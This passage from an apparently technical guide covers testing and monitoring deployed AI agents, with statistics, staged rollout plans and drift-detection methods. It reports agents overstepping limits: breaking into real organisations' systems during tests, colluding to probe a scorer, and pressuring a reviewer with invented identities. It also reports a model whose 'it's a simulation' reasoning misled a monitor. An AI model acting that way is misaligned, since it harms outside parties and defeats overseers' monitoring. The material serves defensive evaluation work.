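Success "at least once in ten attempts" is a lenient standard. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which passes 50% when p is 6.7%. A model can therefore meet the standard while failing 93% of the time. This standard may suit an agent that can retry unnoticed, but one failed identity check might alert somebody. Success on the separate stages of a task is also weaker evidence of success on the whole task than it seems. A system with a 50% chance of passing each of four independent stages gets through all four only 6% of the time.

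These results are historical, since today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accidents in 2026 provided some newer evidence on individual component skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money and failed, but still obtained the accounts it sought. In another organisation's test, an agent left behind accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic found no case in which a model tried to copy itself elsewhere. These observations suggest that some of these skills now work outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how reliably.

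Testers should report each component separately in every round and watch the one the model currently fails, because an improvement there matters more than another gain on a task the model already completes. Deployers can leave out components that don't apply to their system. The furniture shop doesn't hold the model's weights, so its agent cannot copy them from the shop's computers. The shop should instead test whether the agent can raise its own refund limit or create a new user account.

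### Counting unsanctioned actions

An unsanctioned action is one that has an outside effect and that the system was not asked or permitted to take. To count such actions, testers first have to write down what is permitted. The shop's agent may read the order of the customer it is talking to, refund up to €100 on that order, and write to that customer. Under these rules, splitting a €180 refund into two payments is unsanctioned, and so is emailing a supplier. If the staff decided whether split payments count only after reading the results, they could justify either answer.

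Evaluators also need a record of every action, and it should come from the tools the agent uses. If the payment system logs each transfer, the record will include any that the agent leaves out of its own account. Logs should also include blocked attempts, since an agent that tried to email a supplier and failed has shown the same tendency as one that succeeded.

Finally, testers should calculate the rate as the share of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, rather than by counting actions. An agent that breaks a rule may take ten connected steps to do so, and different people reading the log may count those as ten actions or one. The number of actions can still help to describe how far a run went.

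AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) provides the figures for a worked example. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an old and a new simulated network by having seven models attempt a security challenge on them in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, so the proportion of runs with such actions is p = 10/122 = 8.2%.

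The simple standard error from the previous section gives an interval of 3.3% to 13.1%, but it works badly for rare events. Wilson's interval is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With n = 122 and z = 1.96, it runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

If AISI had found nothing in 122 runs, the simple formula would have given an interval of zero width, as if the behaviour were impossible. The upper limit should instead be the true rate r that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. Solving (1 − r)¹²² = 0.05 gives 2.4%, and the shortcut 3/n gives about 2.5%. A clean result would therefore be compatible with an unsanctioned action in about one run in 40.

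The average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the runs divide as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

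Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. If some of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within bounds without those messages and instructions, the true rate for an independent run is lower than the observed rate, and all the intervals in the table are too narrow.

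### What such a rate applies to

AISI ran the models with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to measure the most they could do. The public doesn't get the models in that configuration, so 8.2% is not an estimate of how often a commercial product acts this way. The figure also depends on the prompts. Some were misconfigured and led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and none of the prompts included an instruction to leave outsiders alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters.

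He has a point about the setup, but it can't be the whole explanation. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had correct instructions for solving the task as intended. Mythos 5 was also the worst of eight models in Anthropic's later simulation, which used the same setup for all of them. The open connection made the harm possible, and the model's tendencies affected how often it happened.

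Leaving the filters on would end this kind of test before the agent had a chance to misbehave. Anthropic found that its current filters react within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Testers can instead run the agent without the filters, then pass the recorded actions through each safeguard to see what it would have stopped. Anthropic did this for three incidents with the safeguard from Claude Code's automatic mode and found that it would have denied 66% of one model's actions, 55% of another's, and only 7% of the third's. Since an agent may respond to a block by trying another route, as Mythos 5 often did, testers should also restart some runs from the point of the block.

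A similar method shows which circumstances affect the behaviour. Anthropic took the record of a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, edited the model's input just before the attack, and resumed the run from that point many times. With the record unchanged, the model acted against the company in about 69% of the repeats. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real but acted as if it had permission. Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence against this was unambiguous.

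Simulated tests can also understate or overstate how often a model behaves badly, because it may act differently when it recognises a test. The usual worry is that it will behave better, but it may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's exercise, whenever a model took severely harmful actions, it correctly described the situation in its written reasoning as at least partly fake. Anthropic adds that its automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which would also raise the rate.

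One scenario is not enough even to rank models. Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions less often than Opus 4.8 in the break-in exercise (21% against 39%), but in a different set of tasks it tried to get out of a closed test environment more often (56% against 35%). Neither model carried out a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Testers should therefore report each scenario separately instead of averaging them into one score for "autonomy risk".

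### From an isolated copy to live permissions

Some evidence about an agent only becomes available when people use it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat deploying an agent as a continuing decision and recommend introducing it in stages. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include ten principles for managing agents in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors. One of the principles is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The following plan for the furniture shop combines staged introduction with least privilege.

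| Stage | What the agent can reach | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | A copy of some orders and a payment system that moves no money, with no connection to anything outside | No unsanctioned action in 300 runs, a third of them on tasks with no permitted solution |
| Realistic simulation | The same, with simulated customers, suppliers, fraud alerts and staff who respond to them | No unsanctioned action in 300 new runs |
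| Live, with approval | Real orders, but an employee approves each refund | No proposal outside the permitted scope in 300 conversations |
| Live, with a small limit | Refunds up to €20, and at most €300 a day in total | An employee finds no unsanctioned action in a random 300 of the conversations |
| Live, with the full limit | Refunds up to €100, with a higher daily total | The permission lasts until the next round or trigger |

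The number 300 comes from the 3/n shortcut. With no events in 300 independent runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. To allow one event and still claim a rate below 1%, the shop would need about 475 runs. It has to choose between these rules in advance. If it kept adding runs after a run with an event until the results looked acceptable, it would make the same mistake as someone who keeps rechecking a test until it reaches significance.

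A rate of 1% may still be too high, because with 40 refunds a day it could mean an unauthorized payment every two or three days. The limit on the daily total protects the shop even if all its tests were misleading, because the payment system enforces it and the agent cannot change it.

A large share of the runs should use tasks that have no permitted solution, because the accidents of 2026 often began when a system couldn't complete its task in the intended way. A customer might demand a refund for an order that isn't in the database, or the payment system might be down. The system should say that it can't complete the task, and stop. Before its accidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real, and the tests it did run before release gave no warning of the accidents.

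The simulation has to include consequences. In the simulated networks that AISI used in spring 2026, a model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. For the shop, the simulated bank could freeze the account after three odd payments. Testers could then see whether the agent reports the freeze or looks for a way around it.

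The agent goes back to the isolated copy for testing whenever it gets a new model version or a new tool. During the tests, the shop can keep the old version running if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, an employee has to approve the refunds until the new version passes.

### Tests that caused harm

In 2026, several organisations discovered that their tests had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's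 scorer worked. Because the agents were in contact, they are closer to one very large run than to 1,200 separate ones, so it would be wrong to report the attack as an event in 58% of runs.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. In the case with the most serious effects, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

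Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate can't be compared with AISI's 8.2% because Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. A meaningful rate would count only runs in which the connection was open and the agent had a reason to look beyond its target, and Anthropic hasn't published that number. The count of six was also incomplete, because the automated search had missed a group of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

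Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After replaying the transcripts and questioning the models, it concluded that some of them had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. Testers should treat a model's stated reasons for an unsanctioned action as evidence that needs checking.

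Other organisations had similar accidents. According to Digital Health Insights, Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. At AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

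Detection was slow in most of these cases. All these organisations had logs, but nobody read them in time. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and the alarm came from general network monitoring. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar criticises Anthropic for taking about three months to notice an incident from April, and for starting its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident from January went unnoticed for even longer.

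### What containment a round now needs

Most of the necessary precautions are ordinary, and several would have prevented at least one of these accidents. Testers should block all network connections except those a task requires. Before the round, somebody should try to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment, including any that a contractor runs. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other tests and now requires a specific justification for internet access. Testers should also check that the name of an invented company doesn't belong to a real one. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the fictional target shared its name with an active website.

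The instructions should state which systems the agent may touch, and the task should include a working way for the agent to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to stop failed because of an error in the harness. The model tried seven more times to give up, and eventually broke into another organisation's machine. A tester who looked only at the result would have recorded an aggressive agent and missed the harness error. The test also needs technical limits, because one of its purposes is to find out whether the agent obeys the written ones.

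Each run should start from a clean copy, without files, accounts or messages from earlier runs. This protects outsiders and keeps the runs statistically independent. Limits on time and spending also help. Each run in the Anthropic incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a person plenty of time to intervene.

A monitor should watch each run while it happens and be able to stop it. Many monitors are language models, and the agent's reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning it read stated that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. This is a reason to have at least one monitor that never sees the agent's reasoning. Reading the reasoning can still help, though. The same monitor caught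 the incident involving an internal research model, but would probably have missed it if the model hadn't written about the harm.

If something goes wrong, the testers need a person with the authority to stop the round and a list of people to notify. They also need to allow for lost time. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, and according to ITPro, the company moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security. A pause that long could take up an entire monthly round.

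Better containment also makes rounds harder to compare. If AISI repeated its 122 runs with a restricted connection and a monitor that blocks forbidden actions, fewer agents would reach a real person, even if the models had not changed. Counting blocked attempts removes part of this difference. To measure the rest, testers can run the old model alongside its successor in the new environment, as in any other overlap round. They cannot safely run the new model in the old environment.

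## Watching the system between test rounds

The furniture shop runs its full test every 90 days and can start one early only if monitoring reveals a reason to. If a daily check detects an unannounced change of model within a day, the shop can finish a full test about two weeks later. The quarterly test alone would take 67.5 days on average to detect such a change.

An alarm shows that something has changed since last week, which may justify running a proper test, but it doesn't measure capability. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it is often unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. Before switching on a monitor, the team should write down who checks its alarms, how soon, and which test follows.

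### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column gives examples for the shop.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Functions, capabilities and features | The share of fixed prompts that the agent answers correctly |
| Operational | Infrastructure and level of service | Seconds per answer |
| Human factors | Interaction between people and the system | How often customers ask for an employee |
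| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Orders with hidden instructions to the agent in the delivery notes |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the agent states the legal warranty period correctly |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Hardly measurable in one shop |

Only the definition of functionality mentions capabilities, but three other categories can provide evidence about them. Security monitoring covers whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Human-factors data might reveal the resellers' program, which got more out of the agent without changing the weights. Operational data might show that answers suddenly take half as long, which may mean they come from a different model or a smaller reasoning budget. The other two categories, compliance and large-scale impacts, mostly concern the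 consequences of a system's behavior.

### A small set of prompts every day

The simplest monitor sends the same prompts every day and counts the failures. The shop could use 50 short questions with answers that a program can mark. These questions should not come from the 200 test questions, because the provider trains on the shop's conversations and daily use would soon expose the answers. They should also reach the agent by the same route as customers' questions, or the monitor will miss faults along that route.

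The monitor produces one number per day, which is easy to read but limits what it can find. It covers only situations that the staff thought of, and because it checks single answers, it cannot show harm that builds up over many conversations. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, give the example of psychological effects in people who rely too heavily on chatbots.

Even small running costs can end a monitoring project. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on a version of a public benchmark. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

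### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

One bad day may be chance, but several slightly bad days in a row are better evidence of a change. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h.

Here x(t) is the failure rate on day t. The allowance k usually lies halfway between the normal rate and the rate the tester wants to detect. The threshold h determines how much evidence an alarm requires. Because S cannot fall below zero, a run of good days cannot offset a later rise in the failure rate.

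Suppose the agent normally fails 16% of the daily prompts, and null tests show that this rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The shop sets k = 18 to detect a rise to 20%, and h = 16, which is four standard deviations. In this invented week, the provider changes the model on Tuesday night.

| Day | Failure rate x (%) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 18 | 0 | 0 |
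| Wednesday | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Thursday | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Friday | 22 | 4 | 14 |
| Saturday | 24 | 6 | 20 (alarm) |
| Sunday | 24 | 6 | 26 |

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a single day's value reaches three standard deviations above normal, which is 28% here. That rule would not have detected the change on any day that week.

A lower threshold raises alarms sooner but also raises more false ones. The averages below assume that the daily rates vary independently and follow a bell curve.

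| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 20% | Days to detect a rise to 24% | Alarm in the invented week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 118 | 6.4 | 2.7 | Friday |
| 16 | 336 | 8.4 | 3.3 | Saturday |
| 20 | 930 | 10.4 | 4.0 | Sunday |

After a rise to 20%, S grows by about 2 points a day, so raising h by 4 points delays the alarm by two days. When nothing has changed, the allowance pulls S down by about 2 points a day, and only an unusual run of bad luck can lift it to the threshold. Each 4 points added to h therefore makes false alarms almost three times rarer. If an alarm leads only to the 50-question monthly test, the shop can use h = 12. If an alarm takes the agent offline, h = 20 is more sensible.

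The rule depends heavily on a correct baseline. If the true normal rate is 17% instead of 16%, false alarms with h = 16 occur about every 75 days instead of every 336. An average over 16 days has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so an error of that size is quite likely. The shop should collect several weeks of data before it trusts the alarm.

This sum detects only a rise in failures. To detect a fall, which may mean that users can get more out of the agent, the shop can run a second sum that adds 14 − x each day. With both sums running and h = 16, the shop should expect a false alarm about every 168 days.

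### Checking whether it is still the same model

A new model can have the same failure rate as the old one, so identity checks compare the answers themselves without judging their quality. Unlike the sequential test by Richter and colleagues, these checks don't need a scorer for a particular behaviour.

One approach compares features of the text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five older OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as length, emotional tone and how predictable each text was to a small language model, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a feature's distribution in two samples. When the feature was predictability, the test distinguished all four pairs of different models tried and gave no false alarms in five comparisons of a model with itself. But five comparisons are too few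 to show that false alarms are rare, since even a test with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would have a 5% chance of giving none.

The method also needs large samples. With 22,000 texts per sample, it did not detect when 1% of the texts came from another model, although it did detect a rise from 1% to 5%. It suits a company that already stores thousands of similar answers better than one that would have to buy them.

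Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needed only about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each version. They compare answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matching tokens. The distance between the versions is

D = (average match between two old answers) + (average match between two new answers) − 2 × (average match between an old answer and a new one).

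If two answers from the same version share 20 tokens on average, but an old and a new answer share only 14, D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. D would be close to zero if the model had not changed. To find out how large D can become by chance, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together many times and recalculate D each time.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration. The alterations were watermarks and quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights, for less than $1 each. They flagged 11, whereas false alarms alone would have produced one or two.

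The shop's model is not public, so the shop has to save a set of answers now to compare with later ones. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which ranks each answer against about 100 answers generated by a local copy of the model, but the shop has no local copy.

A much cheaper check uses token probabilities. Before a model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some APIs return the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. They repeat this several times because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, then average the results for each token. Their test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the tokens' old and new averages.

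They compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models. The AUC in the table is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test value than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
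| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. Model equality testing looks weaker here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of these alterations were tiny. The token probabilities reliably revealed the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing reliably detected the change only when half the weights were removed.

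The researchers then sampled 189 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked some providers about earlier cases, but none confirmed a specific change. At the rate they found, the shop would get about one alarm a year, which it could easily follow up with the monthly test. Many alarms would probably come from changes that no customer would notice, since the method detects even very small changes and cannot distinguish new weights from new server software.

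Access is the main obstacle. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A provider can also recognise such short requests and answer them consistently, or refuse them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without probabilities by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, and all others are far behind, the chance of the higher one at temperature T is

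1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

At d = 0 the chance is 50%. If an update raises d to 0.01, the chance at T = 1 rises only to 50.25%, which a tester could hardly detect. At T = 0.001 it rises to almost 100%, so a few requests are enough to detect the change. Prompts without a near tie don't help, because if d falls from 1 to 0.99 at T = 0.001, the same token is chosen practically every time before and after the update.

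To find suitable prompts, the tester sends each random input three times at the lowest temperature and keeps the inputs whose output tokens differ between repeats. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that observes only the output. It fails where near ties between the most likely tokens are too rare to find.

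For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares tool choices. The tester sends fixed requests and records which tool the model selects each time. With enough samples, any difference in how often it selects each tool becomes detectable. Tool choice is closer to the shop's real risk than the first token after "x", but the test could miss a model that selects the refund tool as often as before and enters larger amounts.

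### Trying a new version on live inputs

When the shop knows about a new version in advance, it can run a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives copies of customers' messages while the old version continues to answer. The shop blocks the new version's tools so that it cannot pay anyone, and compares the two versions' answers and proposed refunds.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested the approach on a simulated robot arm through six rounds of upgrades. Shadow runs revealed 40% of the faults that tests in a closed environment had missed. When the researchers installed every upgrade immediately, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With staged checks there were none, although the arm completed slightly fewer tasks (67.4% against 72.9%). Restoring the previous version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour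 drifted after installation, so the shop should practise restoring it before it needs to. These figures come from one simulation and may not apply to a chatbot.

Shadow runs don't show how a new version would handle a long conversation. The customer replies to the old version's answers, so after the first message the new version is responding to a conversation that the old one shaped. The method also roughly doubles the cost per message, and it doesn't help when the provider replaces a version without announcing it.

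### Learning from real use

Real conversations can reveal uses that nobody included in a test. Anthropic's Clio helps analysts study these conversations without having employees read each one. A language model summarises the conversations and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. It drops groups that are too small, so an analyst sees only broad patterns, such as a growing number of requests to split up refund claims.

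This protects customers' right to privacy, but it can hide the first few people who discover a new use. Rao and colleagues also cite Clio's developers as saying that the tool cannot determine with certainty what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to another company's system. The shop can use a summary to come up with new test questions, but not to check whether the agent gave those customers the right answers.

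Action logs are more exact. The shop can record every tool call with the time, the order, the amount, the version of the instructions and whether the payment system allowed it. It can then count blocked calls, repeated refunds on one order and new attempts after a refusal. The resellers would appear as a few accounts with hundreds of short, similar chats. A person or program has to read the logs to find these patterns. When an agent works through several companies' systems, each company may hold only part of the record, and the law may prevent them from sharing entries that contain personal data.

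Complaints are easy to collect and can expose faults that no one was looking for. But they are a biased sample, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who respond tend to be unhappy. A customer who receives too large a refund will rarely report it. Public incident reports have a similar bias because they depend heavily on news coverage, as a participant in one of NIST's workshops pointed out. A rise in reported incidents may mean only that journalists have become more interested. According to a paper by Agarwal and Nene, cited by Rao and colleagues, each incident database also uses its own criteria.

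### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI introduced an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Results from pre-release tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

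The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI also admitted relying too much on short-term user feedback. People often like flattery at first, so a monitor that counts positive ratings could have shown an improvement while the model was getting worse. An identity check would have added nothing, because OpenAI knew it had changed the model.

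The three-day delay was short, and complaints helped end it. A fixed set of prompts could have shortened it further if some had asked for an opinion on obviously bad plans. Suppose the share of replies that praised the plan had risen from 16% to 40%. With the shop's settings, CUSUM would have reached 40 − 18 = 22 on the first day, enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI could also have avoided the delay by running these prompts before the release.

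### Claude's lower answer quality in August and September 2025

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in the servers that run its Claude models. According to the company's notice, quoted in Willison (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became worse from August 29. Another affected some requests to two models from August 26 to September 5. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. Anthropic announced in a status entry of September 12 that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

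Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the problems took so long to find. The company's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints looked like normal variation at first and that Anthropic served the models on three hardware platforms. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters, and the system sometimes selected worse output than it should have. The symptoms differed by model and platform, which made them hard to connect.

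The furniture shop's daily prompts would probably have missed the problem too. If 1% of requests are faulty and every faulty answer is wrong, the failure rate rises from 16% to less than 17%, and CUSUM with h = 16 would take about three months to raise an alarm. Even if 16% of requests had been faulty throughout the worst week and the fault had spoiled a quarter of those answers, the average delay would have been 11 days. The identity checks have the same weakness, because a fault on a few servers leaves most answers normal.

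Anthropic could have shortened the delay by sending the same prompts to each group of servers and comparing the results. If a fault spoils a quarter of the answers from one group, that group's failure rate rises from 16% to 37%, which is enough to trigger an alarm on the first day. The company said afterwards that it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems. Listing recent changes beside the chart of complaints would also have helped, because a routine change to how the company distributed requests made the first fault worse on August 29.

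### The Medicare portal in June 2026

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government correspondence. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

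OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on September 10, using a public inbox that the responsible agency checked once a day. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after it was sent.

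An alarm during the run could have removed the longest part. It might even have prevented the breach, because the agent tried and failed at the first agency before it succeeded at the second, and a monitor could have stopped the run after that first attempt to reach non-public data. Such a monitor has to be very precise at this scale, because wrongly flagging one run in a million produces 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. OpenAI could reduce that number by checking only runs in which an agent contacts an outside system and tries to do more than read public pages.

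The 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email were a delay in reporting, not detection. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's statement, reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A fixed deadline for a first warning, such as three days after an internal record, would have removed most of the delay. Writing to a direct contact at Australia's cybersecurity agency would probably have been faster than emailing a public inbox.

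The Australian side could have noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The agent left at least one trace, a test file that a routine check for unexpected new files on the server might have found. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that, according to Prime Minister Albanese, the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion.

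## Testing for effects on people's rights

An overall failure rate does not show whom the failures affect. The furniture shop's agent could answer 16% of questions wrongly in every round, even if customers who write imperfect English start to receive most of the wrong answers. To detect such a change, testers have to choose a measure for each right that the system might affect and use it in every round.

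### From rights to measurements

A system can begin to threaten a right simply by getting better at its work. The last column of the table gives an example for each right.

| Right | What to measure in each round | How a gain in capability alone can create the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | The gap in outcomes between cases that match except for one personal characteristic | A better reader can infer a person's origin from a school or a turn of phrase, even if the name is missing. |
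| Privacy | How often the system discloses personal facts, or correctly infers facts that a text doesn't state | The same skill at inference works on health, income and religion. |
| Expression and information | Refusals and slant, by topic, language and type of user | A system that recognises a user's politics can tailor its answers to them. |
| Mental integrity | How strongly the system reinforces delusions or manipulates the user in long conversations | Better memory and more persuasive writing increase its influence on a vulnerable person. |
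| Fair procedure | Errors in decisions about people, and whether the stated reason is the real one | People stop checking a system that is usually right, and its wrong reasons become more convincing. |

Privacy needs two tests, one for disclosure and one for inference. To test disclosure, the shop can add 50 invented customers to its test database, each with one unusual detail, and try to obtain those details while logged in as other customers. Inference is harder to test because the shop needs real messages from volunteers who have told it the true answers about themselves. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred personal attributes with high accuracy from text that never stated them. The inference test measures only what the agent could infer, so the shop also has to check whether the agent mentions such guesses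 to customers or acts on them. An agent with tools can also open files that nobody gave it, as in the Medicare case.

To test whether the agent's procedure is fair, testers can fix the problem it gives as the reason for a rejection and see whether the decision changes. If the agent rejects a claim because the receipt is missing, they submit the same claim with a receipt. If the agent still rejects it and now cites the photographs, the first reason did not explain the decision. The shop can compare the share of rejections that persist after the stated problem is fixed from one round of testing to the next.

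### Face analysis before and after a public audit

One early repeated audit tested services that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In May 2017, the Gender Shades project tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on photographs of members of parliament. It sent the companies the results in December and publicly named the companies in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two additional companies and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

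| Company | Error on all faces, 2017 | Error on all faces, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and errors fell most for the group that had the most. The publicity probably helped, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may have improved as well.

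When IBM repeated the test itself, it found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its service was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted the more likely answer every time. Using IBM's figure for the second round would have made the improvement look almost twice as large.

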